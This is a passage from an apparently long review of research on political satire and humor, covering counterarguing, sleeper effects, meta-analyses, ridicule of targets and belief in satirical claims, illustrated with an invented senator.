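| Looking for flaws in the arguments | 3.16 | 2.10 | 2.39 |
| Support for Obamacare | 3.40 | 2.99 | 3.06 |

Colbert's viewers found the political points much harder to think about than Stewart's viewers did, and looked for flaws much less, by 1.06 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations. Colbert's clip was not more persuasive despite getting less scrutiny. His viewers supported the law about as much as the control group did, while Stewart's viewers, who looked hardest for flaws, supported it more than the control group (*d* of about 0.34).

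It is hard to say which way either clip should have moved people. Stewart mocked Obama for sneaking in a tax, and Colbert's character attacked a law that Colbert himself might have been defending. The same score on the scale would mean opposite things for a viewer who took Colbert literally and a viewer who saw through him and looked for flaws in the pundit's case. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the court's ruling, the subject of both clips. The discounting questions also had low internal consistency this time, with a reliability of .56, when researchers usually want at least .70.

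Within the groups, people who looked harder for flaws tended to agree less with the message. In the cartoon experiment, each extra point on the scrutiny scale went with 0.22 points less support for health care reform, after LaMarre and colleagues controlled for ideology and interest in the issue. In the late-night experiment, each extra point went with 0.21 points less agreement with the ruling but almost no difference in support for the law. These figures don't show that scrutiny lowered agreement, since people who dislike a message have more reason to look for flaws in it. Neither experiment included a serious version of the same arguments, so the results can show differences between two kinds of satire but not whether humor itself reduces objections.

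Satire doesn't always make people argue back less. Becker and Anderson's *Using humor to engage the public on climate change* reports an experiment with 141 people. An ironic video from The Onion, which pretended that global warming is a hoax, led viewers to think more about the message and to counterargue more. Viewers quickly discounted a Weather Channel video that joked about both believers and skeptics. On the capacity account, the irony should have left viewers less able to argue. But some of those who argued with The Onion may have been objecting to the idea that warming is a hoax, and so agreeing with the video's real point.

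### When absorption and amusement pull apart

Boukes and colleagues compared satirical items with regular news to see how satire affects attitudes. Young adults were more absorbed in the satire than in the news, and this difference was greater than among older people. People who were more absorbed tended to counterargue less, and those who counterargued less tended to have a more negative attitude toward the target. So far, the results support the idea that satire harms its target by keeping the audience too absorbed to object.

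But Boukes and colleagues also found that people who thought the satire was funnier ended up with a more positive attitude toward its target. This was especially true of people who already agreed with the satire or lacked background knowledge. Perhaps laughing at the target makes it seem harmless, or amusement leads people to discount the criticism.

Opposing effects like these could explain why experiments often find that humor reduces counterarguing but doesn't change attitudes overall. Suppose absorption in a sketch about Hale lowers his average rating by four points, and amusement at it raises the rating by four. A researcher would find no difference in average rating between people who saw the sketch and people who didn't, even though the sketch affected many viewers. A version that was gripping but not funny might lower Hale's rating more.

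Absorption may not be what makes viewers argue back less. Researchers can randomly assign people to watch satire or news, but not to be absorbed or amused. People who already dislike Hale may become more absorbed in a sketch that mocks him and also raise fewer objections to it. Absorption would then be correlated with fewer objections even if neither caused the other. To test whether absorption has an effect, researchers would have to vary it directly, for example by interrupting only some viewers.

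If humor persuades because people don't argue back, then giving them objections beforehand should protect them. Inoculation applies this idea by warning people of a coming attack and refuting some of its arguments in advance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes Compton's test of this method against late-night jokes about politicians. The written warning gave no protection, and in some cases it made people think worse of the candidate. Compton suggested that a warning about something as trivial as a comedy show surprised people into reconsidering their support. The failure is compatible with the capacity account, because viewers who are busy working out a joke may be unable to use the objections they were given. It also makes sense if the jokes, like Joke B, contained little to refute.

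### Does a joke gain influence later?

The strongest reason to worry about jokes that listeners discount is the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time as people forget why they discounted it. A listener might dismiss the claim about the lobbyist because it came from a comedian, then remember the claim a month later but not where she heard it.

The idea goes back to the Second World War, when the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied films that the US Army showed to soldiers. One film had changed some opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group later proposed that such delays occur because people stop connecting a message with its untrustworthy source.

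Psychologists distinguish an absolute sleeper effect from a relative one. Suppose people rate Hale at 50 on average before hearing anything. One group hears a serious accusation and rates him at 42, while another hears the same accusation in a joke and rates him at 49. A month later, the first group's rating has risen to 46. If the second group's rating has fallen to 46, the joke has gained influence, and the effect is absolute. If it is still 49, the effect is only relative. The gap between the groups has narrowed from seven points to three because the serious accusation lost some of its influence. Relative effects are much easier to find, but they don't show that the joke will hurt Hale more in a month than it does today.

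Absolute sleeper effects proved so hard to reproduce that by the mid-1970s some psychologists wanted to give up on the idea. Others then ran more than a dozen experiments and found conditions that produced one reliably. Participants had to take note of the message's important arguments, learn the reason for discounting it only after they had received it, and rate the communicator's trustworthiness immediately afterward. The researchers concluded that the message and the reason for discounting it begin with roughly equal and opposite effects, but the effect of the reason wears off faster. When psychologists later pooled the available studies, they found that persuasion grew more when both the arguments and the reason for discounting had a strong initial impact, when people were motivated or able to think about the message, and when the reason for discounting came last.

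The sleeper effect is real, but comedy rarely meets its conditions. People usually know they are watching a comedian before the first joke, so they can discount each claim as they hear it. If the capacity account is right, they are also too busy working out the jokes to take in the arguments. Joke A might still have a delayed effect on someone who notices the claim about the lobbyist and thinks about it before dismissing it. A speaker who makes an accusation with a straight face and only later says she was kidding comes closer to the laboratory procedure, because her listeners take in the claim before they learn of a reason to discount it.

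Nabi and colleagues' delayed measurement remains suggestive, but a single result is weak evidence when the effect is so sensitive to procedure. LaMarre and colleagues questioned their viewers only once, right after the clips, so they would have missed any delayed effect. A convincing test would present the same claim in a joke and in a serious message, measure belief in it immediately and several weeks later, and include a group that heard neither. Researchers would also need to ask participants at the end whether they remembered that the claim came from a joke, since the explanation depends on people forgetting this or on it no longer mattering to them.

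## How much does political humor change attitudes on average?

Experiments on political satire often contradict each other. Most are small, so chance alone would produce some of the disagreement. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a meta-analysis of light (Horatian) and harsh (Juvenalian) satire, covers 33 studies with 7,469 participants, or about 226 per study. Suppose a joke about Hale really lowers his average rating by 6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, so that *d* is 0.24. A researcher who splits 226 people evenly between the joke and a control message would get a statistically significant result less than half the time, and would otherwise report no detectable effect.

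A meta-analysis reduces this problem by averaging many experiments and giving the more precise ones more weight. Its average still depends on which experiments the researchers include and what each one compared the humor with.

### The average for humor in general

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, pooled 89 studies of humor from various fields. They found a weak but statistically significant effect on persuasion (*r* = .13, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.26). The effect was largest on what people knew (*r* = .23) and smaller on their attitudes (.12) and on what they intended to do (.09).

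A correlation of .12 corresponds to the 6 points in the example about Hale. If we picked one person who had heard the joke and one who hadn't, the first would rate Hale lower about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the joke had no effect.

Walter and colleagues also found no sleeper effect in the pooled studies, which weakens the case for the delayed persuasion that Nabi and colleagues reported. More intense humor was more persuasive up to a point and less persuasive beyond it. The usual explanation is that mild humor fails to attract attention, while very intense humor overwhelms the message. Among people who cared a lot about the subject, humor was more persuasive when it was related to the message. Joke A is related humor because it is about the housing bill, whereas a joke about airline food before a routine on housing is unrelated.

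Advertising researchers have found a similar drop from early reactions to later ones. Across 369 pooled correlations, humor improved people's attitude toward an advertisement about twice as much as their attitude toward the brand. It also made people more willing to buy, even though it lowered the credibility of the source and had no detectable effect on their favorable or unfavorable thoughts. These results may not apply to satire. An advertiser gains if some of the audience's good mood carries over to the product, but a satirist usually wants people to think worse of someone, and a good mood may make that harder.

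### Compared with what?

Suppose one group reads an unrelated text and rates Hale at 50. A second group reads a serious article accusing him of letting a lobbyist write his bill and rates him at 44. A third reads the same accusation in a series of jokes and rates him at 45. The jokes are persuasive, since they lowered Hale's rating by five points relative to the unrelated text, but the humor adds nothing, since the serious article lowered it by six. A reader who saw only the comparison between the jokes and the serious article might wrongly conclude that the jokes were harmless.

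O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) warn against this mistake in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. When two messages are both highly effective, the difference between them is small, and so is the reported effect size.

A speechwriter deciding whether to add jokes needs to know how the jokes compare with the serious article. For anyone worried about influence that truthfulness evaluations miss, comparing the jokes with the unrelated text matters at least as much. If the accusation is false, a fact-checker can catch it in the serious article but may find no claim to check in the jokes. Jokes only as persuasive as the article could therefore do the same damage with less risk of detection.

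The National Communication Association describes an experiment that compared a satirical fact-check with both a regular fact-check and an unrelated news item. Participants read a newspaper article about crime, which in some versions contained false information, and then read one of the three. The satirical fact-check reduced agreement with the false information about as much as the regular one did. Without the group that read the unrelated item, the researchers could not have told from the two similar averages whether both fact-checks had worked or neither had.

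In *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, Burgers and Brugman (2022) pooled 70 experiments on satirical news with 22,969 participants and found only limited evidence that satire was persuasive overall. They compared satire separately with regular news that had similar content and with irrelevant or no information. People learned more from satire than from irrelevant messages, but no more than from regular news. Satire put them in a better mood than regular news did and made them discount the message more.

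Researchers choose between these control groups partly according to who they think watches satire. Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025), in *More engagement equals more persuasion*, explain that some researchers think viewers rarely follow the news and first hear about a subject from a comedian, so they compare satire with irrelevant material. Others think viewers already follow the news, since the jokes often require background knowledge, so they compare satire with regular reporting.

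The 2022 meta-analysis found similar persuasive effects in both comparisons, but most of its experiments had only one kind of control group. The similarity therefore comes largely from comparing different experiments, with different clips and audiences. When Brugman and colleagues put both control groups in the same experiments, satire about a company increased distrust compared with regular news about that company, but not compared with irrelevant news. They suggest that the regular news, which was neutral in tone, may have raised trust in the company. If an ordinary report about the housing bill raised Hale's rating from 50 to 53, for example, jokes that left it at 50 would seem to have lowered it by three points.

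### How much the effect varies

An average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular joke if the effects vary widely. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured this variation for 30 choices a persuader might face, such as whether to tell a story or cite statistics. Their data came from 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. For humor, they reanalyzed 58 effects that Walter and colleagues had collected from comparisons of humorous and nonhumorous messages.

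The average correlation was .119, with a plausible range of .060 to .178 (the 95% confidence interval), so the average is very likely above zero. O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated that the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall between −.30 and .50 (the 95% prediction interval). On Hale's scale, a humorous attack could do anything from 16 points less damage than a serious one to 29 points more.

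If true effects follow a bell curve around the average, this range implies that humor would make a message less persuasive in somewhat more than a quarter of new studies. In nearly a fifth of them, the correlation would be above .30, which Holbert counts as large. An evaluator who tested a single joke from an AI system could easily get a result from either end of the range and would learn little about the system's other jokes.

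Most other choices about the form of a message also have unreliable effects. The median of the 30 average correlations was about .10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. The amount of evidence was one exception. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive, and the whole prediction interval was above zero. Humor was slightly more effective than most of these choices, but its effect was less predictable, since only three of them had a wider prediction interval.

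### Which satire moves which people?

Some of the variation may come from differences in audiences and material. Burgers and Brugman found that satire was more persuasive among Republicans than among other voters, and more persuasive in student samples than in general population samples. Satire on television was more persuasive than satire online or in print. Satire had stronger effects when it targeted social actors, such as politicians and journalists, than when it targeted issues. Participants' gender made no difference.

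The result for Republicans may reflect the kind of satire used in the experiments. Most of them took place in the United States. If they relied mainly on liberal comedians, Republicans would have had more room to move toward the comedian's view than Democrats who already held it. The result for students suggests that experiments on campus overstate satire's effect on the wider public.

Satire had weaker effects online and in print than on television, so language models' jokes may also persuade less, since most are delivered as text, without a performer's timing or an audience's laughter. But satire about social actors had stronger effects. Joke B is of this more persuasive type because it attacks Hale himself rather than his policies, and it is also the joke that contains no claim a fact-checker could check.

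These patterns come from comparisons between experiments, which were not randomly assigned to use television clips or recruit students. If researchers who used television clips also recruited more students, the effect of one could look like an effect of the other. Even a real pattern may not help much with prediction. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages for particular kinds of message or audience, and 97% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. When they specified two conditions at once, 99% of the intervals did. Choosing the single most favorable condition typically raised the average correlation by only about .06.

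### Effects that cancel out

An average effect close to zero may hide two effects that cancel out, as the effects of absorption and amusement seemed to in the study by Boukes and colleagues. Droog and Burgers looked for such opposing effects in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, which reports six experiments with 3,139 people. They compared humorous messages with nonhumorous ones, including satire that was not meant to be funny.

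Humorous satire had little overall effect on attitudes, but Droog and Burgers identified four ways it seemed to influence agreement with the message. People found it funnier and felt less angry, and both responses were associated with more agreement. But they also discounted it more and felt less worried, which were associated with less agreement. The role of worry makes sense for a subject like climate change, which the first experiment covered, because someone who has laughed about global warming may worry less about it and so have less reason to agree that anything needs to be done.

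The result for amusement conflicts with the study by Boukes and colleagues, in which amusement seemed to help the target of the satire. Amusement may make satire more or less persuasive, depending on whether the audience laughs along with the criticism or stops taking it seriously.

Researchers estimate this kind of effect, called an indirect effect, by multiplying how much the joke changes a response, such as amusement, by how much agreement changes with that response. The invented figures below are all in standard deviations.

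| Response | Change caused by the joke | Change in agreement per unit of response | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Discounting | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Total | | | +0.01 |

A researcher who measured only agreement would almost certainly conclude that the joke had no effect, because she would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.01.

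Now suppose a writer keeps the joke just as funny but halves the increase in discounting, perhaps by following the joke with a plain statement of fact. The negative effect shrinks to −0.045 and the total rises to +0.055. If the writer prevented all of the extra discounting, the total would be +0.10. That is only half of what researchers usually call a small effect, but it is ten times the original total, and a test of the original joke would not have revealed it.

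It may be impossible in practice to make a line more amusing without also making listeners discount it more, because the exaggeration that makes it funny may also lead them not to take it seriously. Separating the two responses would probably take a lot of trial and error. A language model could make this easier by producing many versions of the same joke for the writer to test.

### What viewers' bodies showed

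People may not notice or admit how satire affects them, so *Cognitive, Emotional and Excitative Responses to Satirical News* (Droog, Burgers and Mann, 2022) also measured physical reactions. The researchers recorded the heart rate and skin conductance of 72 Dutch speakers, mostly students, in a laboratory. A slower heart rate indicates more mental effort, and higher skin conductance indicates more arousal. Each person watched three videos, all from either the satirical show *Zondag met Lubach* or the regular news program *NOS Journaal*. Both sets covered a ban on fireworks, more nuclear energy and the abolition of the Dutch referendum.

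The satire did not make viewers work harder, judging by their heart rates and their own reports, which is some evidence against the capacity account of why people argue back less. Viewers of the satire also reported paying less attention and had lower skin conductance than viewers of the news. Droog and colleagues suggest that the satire viewers may have relaxed because the source was a comedian, which would fit the discounting account.

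Satire had no significant direct effect on agreement with the videos' messages, but it had opposing indirect effects through happiness and hopefulness. It raised happiness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of happiness was associated with 0.17 points more agreement. The indirect effect is the product of these two numbers, +0.14. Satire also lowered hopefulness by 0.51 points, and each extra point of hopefulness was associated with 0.22 points more agreement, for an indirect effect of −0.11. Droog and colleagues recommend that satirists who want to change minds appeal to viewers' emotions without being so critical that viewers lose hope.

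Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals were .01 to .33 for happiness and −.27 to −.01 for hopefulness, so both barely exclude zero. The sample was smaller than planned because the university closed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some viewers may also have felt happier because they already agreed with what they were watching.

None of the physical measures explained the changes in agreement. Droog and colleagues initially found a curve like the one in Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis, with agreement highest at moderate levels of skin conductance, but it was no longer significant once they accounted for the other responses. Viewers' physical reactions also did not correlate with the feelings they reported, so an evaluator should not substitute one for the other.

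The results for worry also depend on the comparison group. Viewers of *Zondag met Lubach* felt more worried than viewers of the regular news, but in the six later experiments, people felt less worried after humorous satire than after nonhumorous messages. Satire may worry people more than a neutral report because it criticizes, but less than serious criticism because it is funny.

Few researchers have collected the data needed to detect opposing effects like these. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026) reviews 34 experiments on humor outside advertising. Only five measured whether people felt amused or otherwise positive afterward, and only about a quarter tested for indirect effects. When one of the other experiments found no change in attitudes, its data couldn't show whether the humor had no effect or had opposing effects that cancelled out.

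## Does ridicule harm the people and groups it targets?

Experiments on satirical news found stronger effects when the satire targeted politicians and other social actors than when it targeted issues. One reason may be that a comedian can lower someone's standing with less information than it takes to change minds about a policy. Joke B can turn a tenant against Senator Hale without telling her anything he has done, but a joke meant to turn her against the housing bill has to give her some idea of what the bill would do, such as raise her rent.

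*The Bitter Laughter* describes discrediting someone as spoiling their image in front of others. The target may come to seem inadequate, like a stupid politician, or harmful, like a wicked one. Joke B makes Hale look inadequate. Joke A also makes him look harmful, at least to listeners who think lobbyists write bad laws.

A listener can think less of Hale and still support his bill. But her support may weaken later, when Hale defends the bill in a speech and she no longer trusts him.

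### Satire compared with direct criticism

Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker tested whether humor softens criticism of a person or makes it more damaging. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025), published by the business school where Rucker teaches, describes their experiments. In the first, about 1,300 people each watched one YouTube video about one of 20 well-known men. Half saw satire and half saw direct criticism. The satire of the football player Tom Brady, whom critics accused of having footballs deflated, was a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, and the direct criticism came from a press conference. Viewers rated the two kinds of video as equally critical, but they rated the men's reputations lower after the satire.

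The journalist Emma Young (2025) calls the difference slight in *Satire “sharpens the blade” of criticism*. With about 650 people in each group, even a difference of about 3 points on the 100-point scale used for Hale (0.11 standard deviations) would have been statistically significant. A comedy sketch also differs from a press conference in more than humor, including who is speaking and how much of the video is about the target.

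Jazaieri and Rucker ran more controlled experiments with headlines. Nearly 300 people read a short description of José Mourinho, a soccer manager known for getting fired or suspended, then saw his photo by itself, with a headline criticizing his record, or with a headline making fun of it. Mourinho's reputation was lowest among those who saw the satirical headline. The result was the same for a fictitious person and for a female celebrity, so it does not depend on what people already thought of Mourinho.

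With roughly 100 people per group, a difference had to reach about 0.28 standard deviations, or 7 points on Hale's scale, to be statistically significant. Small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the slight difference in the video experiment may be closer to the true effect.

### Does satire make its target seem less human?

Jazaieri and Rucker think satire does more damage because it dehumanizes people, reducing a person to a caricature so that others forget he has thoughts and feelings. Their first evidence came from 10,455 public comments on the 40 videos. Software found fewer words associated with human qualities or mental states in the comments on the satirical videos.

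This is a crude measure. Kellogg Insight quotes a relatively high-scoring comment, posted under a critical video about Jeff Bezos, that ended "think about it, idiot trolls." The writer was telling other commenters to think and said nothing about Bezos's mind. People may also write jokes under comedy videos and arguments under serious ones, whatever they think of the target.

Next, 185 people saw headlines about Mourinho and rated how capable he was of acting with intention, thinking in complex ways and feeling emotion. They rated him lower after the satirical headline than after the critical one. Emma Young reports that these ratings were linked to his reputation. But the lower ratings could be a result of lost respect for Mourinho rather than a cause of it.

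A further experiment, with 477 people, tested the explanation more directly. Participants watched either satire or direct criticism of Kevin Burns, a former chief executive of the e-cigarette company Juul. Among those who then imagined an outdoor scene, satire again harmed his reputation more than direct criticism did. Those who instead imagined a "positive, relaxed, and comfortable interaction" with Burns rated his reputation the same after satire as after direct criticism.

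Imagining a friendly chat with Burns closed the gap between the two groups' ratings of him, which suggests that the exercise undid something specific to satire. If it had simply made people like him more, it should have raised his ratings in both groups and left the gap in place. In a follow-up about another celebrity, people who watched satire and then imagined a positive encounter rated the celebrity as more human and as having a better reputation.

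If this holds up, it matters for jokes that contain no factual claim. For example, Hale's staff can't correct Joke B, but they could show him talking with tenants. The exercise worked without refuting anything, whereas Compton's warnings about late-night jokes did not protect candidates.

People gave all of these ratings soon after seeing a single video or headline. In Hammoudi (2025), *No laughing matter*, Rucker goes well beyond this evidence, suggesting that online satire probably "opened the gates" to the booing of Taylor Swift at the 2025 Super Bowl. But rival fans had a simpler reason to boo her, since her boyfriend was playing in the game.

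### A satirical article about McDonald's

Ridicule had a weaker effect in the experiments by Brugman and colleagues. Satire increased distrust of a company only in comparison with neutral news about the same company. One group read an article adapted from The Onion about McDonald's promoting healthier food with the slogan "You can't run from us forever." The researchers told this group that the article came from a website that makes fun of current affairs. A second group read a neutral report on the healthier menu, and a third read a neutral report about Adidas adding more sustainable clothing. The researchers ran the experiment with 679 Americans and 675 Dutch people.

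The pattern was the same in both countries, both for general trust in McDonald's and for belief that the company was truly committed to helping people make healthy choices. If the neutral report raised trust by passing on good news about the menu, the satire may only have prevented that gain, because it gave the same news along with a reason to disbelieve it. A company that has paid for a publicity campaign would still count losing that gain as damage.

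The Americans' doubts about the company's commitment to health averaged 5.69 out of 7, so satire could not have increased them much. This can't fully explain why the Americans doubted that commitment no more than the Adidas group did, because the Dutch showed the same pattern with an average of only 4.65.

Among American participants, enjoyment seems to have offset part of the satire's effect on distrust. They enjoyed the satire more than the neutral articles, and people who enjoyed what they read distrusted McDonald's less. Compared with the Adidas report, the satire had an indirect effect of −0.30 on general distrust through enjoyment (95% confidence interval −0.41 to −0.19). Once Brugman and colleagues accounted for enjoyment, readers of the satire distrusted McDonald's more than readers of the Adidas report did. Dutch participants enjoyed the satire no more than the neutral articles,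 so their data showed no such indirect effect.

Brugman and colleagues suggest that people who enjoyed the joke dismissed it as only a joke. Alternatively, people who already liked McDonald's may have enjoyed reading about it more, whatever the article said.

Readers also found the satire less meaningful and thought-provoking than the neutral articles, and those who found what they read less meaningful distrusted McDonald's more. Brugman and colleagues had predicted that satire would persuade people by being enjoyable and meaningful, but in their data both qualities were associated with more trust in McDonald's.

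The experiment included no serious article criticizing McDonald's, so it can't show whether the humor had any effect beyond that of the criticism itself. Jazaieri and Rucker did compare humorous criticism with serious criticism. The table lists what can be learned from comparing each pair of groups.

| Satire compared with | What the comparison tests | Jazaieri and Rucker | Brugman and colleagues |
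|---|---|---|---|
| No information or criticism about the target's conduct | Whether satire does any harm | Worse reputation, in the headline experiments | No detectable difference |
| A neutral report on the same subject | Whether satire leaves a worse impression than ordinary news | Not tested | More distrust |
| Serious criticism | Whether humor adds to the harm | Worse reputation | Not tested |

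The results in the first row conflict, perhaps because Jazaieri and Rucker's targets were people. If satire harms people by making them seem less human, it should harm a company like McDonald's less, because people don't think a company has feelings in the first place. Researchers could test this with matched jokes about a company and its chief executive. The difference could also come from the material, because readers have more time to think of objections while reading an article than while glancing at a headline under a photo. Each article experiment used only one set of articles about one company, so another joke might have worked better.

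### Tina Fey and Sarah Palin

In real campaigns, people may see the same person ridiculed for weeks. In 2008, the comedian Tina Fey repeatedly played Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president, on *Saturday Night Live*. Kellogg Insight cites a study in which the impersonation reduced people's approval of Palin. But it also cites a study in which people who watched political comedy had a better opinion of the US Congress than people who watched traditional political news.

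Fey's real audience chose to watch her, which makes it hard to tell how much her sketches changed their opinion of Palin. Suppose her viewers rated Palin at 40 out of 100 and everyone else rated Palin at 50. If the viewers had already rated Palin at 42 before the sketches, Fey could be responsible for at most 2 of those 10 points.

Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning the same people before and after a broadcast. But people who watch political comedy may also follow the news more closely, and Palin gave some damaging television interviews during the same weeks, so a fall in viewers' ratings of her could be a reaction to her own interviews. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers have measured.

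Random assignment would solve this problem, but some participants would then be people who would never have watched Fey at home, and they might react differently from her usual audience. Experiments are therefore better for finding out what effects a sketch can have, while surveys are better for finding out who sees it.

### Jokes about groups

People often worry that jokes about a group, such as women or Muslims, spread prejudice against it. In *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, Ford and Ferguson (2004) proposed prejudiced norm theory, the idea that such jokes mainly affect what seems acceptable.

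According to the theory, a listener who takes a joke as a joke stops judging its content critically. By going along with it, she tacitly agrees with the teller that making light of discrimination is fine in this setting. People who are already prejudiced are the most likely to go along. They then use this shared standard to decide what they can say or do, and express prejudice they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

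Dismissing a claim about Hale as "only a joke" should protect the listener from believing it. Under this theory, though, dismissing a joke about a group that way may be how the harm occurs, because it also makes objecting to discrimination seem humorless. In The Conversation, Ford describes research suggesting that the belief that "a joke is just a joke" may cause some of the harm, because it trivializes the mistreatment of the people in the joke.

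*Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events* (Ford, 2000) tested the idea on people high in hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism toward women. Sexist jokes made these people more tolerant of a sexist event than neutral jokes or serious sexist statements did. The effect was weaker when Ford told participants to interpret the jokes as they would a serious message. Both results fit the theory.

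Newswise's *Sexist Humor No Laughing Matter, Researcher Says* describes later experiments by Ford and three graduate students. In one, men high in sexism were willing to donate less to a women's organization after reading sexist jokes, but not after reading serious sexist statements or neutral jokes. In another, men watched comedy clips and then decided how to divide budget cuts among student groups. After watching sexist clips, the more sexist men made larger cuts to a women's group.

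Other researchers have looked for changes in attitudes and often found none. Olson, Maio and Hobden reported in 1999 that disparaging humor had no effect on stereotypes and attitudes. More recently, researchers showed people either jokes about obesity or film and television clips mocking obese characters, and neither changed attitudes toward obese people. These results fit a theory in which jokes release existing prejudice. But the jokes also did not make people more accepting of jokes about obesity, which the theory might have predicted, at least among people who were already prejudiced.

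### Replications and limits

At least one careful test did not support the theory. Thomae and Viki reported in 2013 that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more likely to say they would act like the man in a series of date-rape scenarios. In *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, McLatchie and Thomae (2023) repeated the experiment twice, with 530 men in all, compared with 107 in the original. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, and the jokes did not appear to have the effect reported in 2013.

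In both experiments, one group read four sexist jokes and one non-sexist joke, and the other read one sexist joke and four non-sexist jokes. Neither experiment reproduced the effect, and in the first the jokes had a significant effect in the opposite direction. McLatchie and Thomae then combined the results with the original data and calculated a Bayes factor of 0.04, which means the data were about 25 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

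The replications were limited because they did not check whether participants were paying attention, and because participants found even the control jokes fairly sexist. In the second replication, the control jokes scored 3.10 out of 7 for sexism and the sexist jokes 3.83, so the two sets did not seem very different to the people reading them. McLatchie and Thomae also note that their results do not refute the whole theory. They tested an extreme outcome, and sexist jokes could still affect tolerance of everyday discrimination or donations to a women's group. Findings of those effects now need large, preregistered replications too.

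The theory also barely applies to Hale. According to the research McLatchie and Thomae summarize, disparaging humor releases prejudice only against groups that society views ambivalently, such as Muslims and gay men. It doesn't do so for politicians or terrorists, presumably because people already feel free to insult them. If Joke B damages Hale, it probably does so by changing how people see him rather than by making them feel free to say what they already thought.

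### When audiences disagree about the target

Satire can also harm people the satirist did not mean to target. The creators of the 1970s television comedy *All in the Family* wanted viewers to laugh at its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker, but researchers found in 1974 that viewers who shared his views liked him and thought he had a point.

LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, studied the same problem with Stephen Colbert, who played a conservative pundit and almost never broke character. They showed 332 students a three-minute clip in which he interviewed Amy Goodman, a liberal radio host, and told her that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. Conservative and liberal students found him equally funny, but more conservative students were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals.

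Conservative students were also more likely to think that Colbert was conservative. Each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale of political views went with 0.12 points more agreement, on a five-point scale, that he was. That makes a difference of about 0.7 points between the most liberal and the most conservative students. The tendency is modest, and many students on both sides must have read him the other way.

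In WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre explains that conservatives knew Colbert was doing satire and parodying a conservative, but thought his real target was liberal thinking. She rejects some journalists' conclusion that conservatives were too dim to get the joke. So a viewer can recognize a joke, enjoy it, and still take away a message its author never intended.

LaMarre and colleagues argue that this kind of satire polarizes audiences, but every student in their experiment watched the same clip, with no control group, so they couldn't tell whether the clip had changed anyone's views. Students who thought Colbert favored placing reporters with military units tended to favor it too. He may have influenced them, or they may have assumed that a comedian they liked agreed with them.

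Students who watched Colbert's show more often were less likely to think he meant what he said, so familiarity may help people recognize a satirist's intent. Someone who sees a clip without knowing its author has less information for judging that intent. A researcher using a clip like Colbert's to study opinions of Hale would need to ask viewers whom they thought the comedian was mocking.

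## Does it matter whether the audience knows the content is not literal?

Suppose a satirical website turns Joke A into a mock news story with the headline "Senator Hale Finishes Audiobook of Housing Bill on Drive to Vote." One reader believes that Hale listened to the bill in his car. Another knows that the site made the story up but thinks less of Hale anyway. A "satire" label above the headline could correct the first reader's belief. The second reader already knows what the label would tell her, so it can't be expected to restore her opinion of Hale.

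### When people believe the joke

Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2022), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, used a survey that followed Americans for six months in 2019. Every two weeks, they picked the ten false political stories getting the most attention on Facebook and asked participants whether a plain summary of each was true. Of the 120 false claims, 48 came from satirical sites. In one satirical headline, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez claimed not to speak English when confronted with details of her Green New Deal. Participants saw a statement that she had claimed this to avoid questions, with no sign that it came from satire.

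Among the 480 Democrats and Republicans in the analysis, an average of 7% called a satirical claim "definitely true," compared with 9% for the other falsehoods. About 16% said this of the most widely believed satirical claim. Some of these people probably didn't mean it, since survey participants sometimes endorse a claim because it suits their party. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, an average of 4% called false claims that the researchers had invented "definitely true." If the same share of answers was insincere in 2019, about 3% of participants sincerely believed the average satirical claim, and perhaps 12% believed the most successful one.

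These figures don't show how many people who read satire believe it. Some participants may have heard a claim from a friend who repeated it as fact, and others may have guessed. Poulsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain summary may sound more plausible than the original joke.

People with more education or more interest in politics believed falsehoods less, whatever the source of the claim. People who trusted their intuition about facts, saw truth as political or were prone to conspiracy thinking believed falsehoods more, but these traits made less difference for satirical claims. Republicans believed falsehoods more than Democrats did, and this gap was also smaller for satire.

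People are usually more likely to believe a falsehood when it makes their own party look good, but survey respondents were unusually likely to reject such claims when they came from satire. Poulsen and colleagues suggest that people find jokes that favor their side funnier and so dismiss them as jokes. That could only explain the answers of people who had already come across the joke, because the survey statements weren't funny. Alternatively, the satirical claims that favored a party may have been more far-fetched.

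Claims from popular stories were also more widely believed, especially if the stories were satirical. People rejected satirical claims more readily than other falsehoods only when the story had fewer than about 50,000 likes, comments and shares. Popularity may make satire more believable, or people may share satire more when it sounds true.

### Labeling satire

Poulsen and colleagues expect satire labels to work unusually well, because corrections are more effective when they explain how a mistake arose. A reader who learns only that Hale never listened to the bill in his car may wonder why anyone reported that he did, and the label "satire" explains why. This fits earlier research on false Facebook posts, in which labels identifying posts as humor worked better than warnings from fact-checkers or other users.

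Someone still has to decide what to label as satire. Under its *Satire Policy*, the fact-checking organization Lead Stories calls an untrue story satire if it is funny, mocks or criticizes people or ideas, and would strike a reasonable person as a joke. The last criterion helps separate satire from hoaxes, but the readers who most need the label are those who don't recognize the story as a joke.

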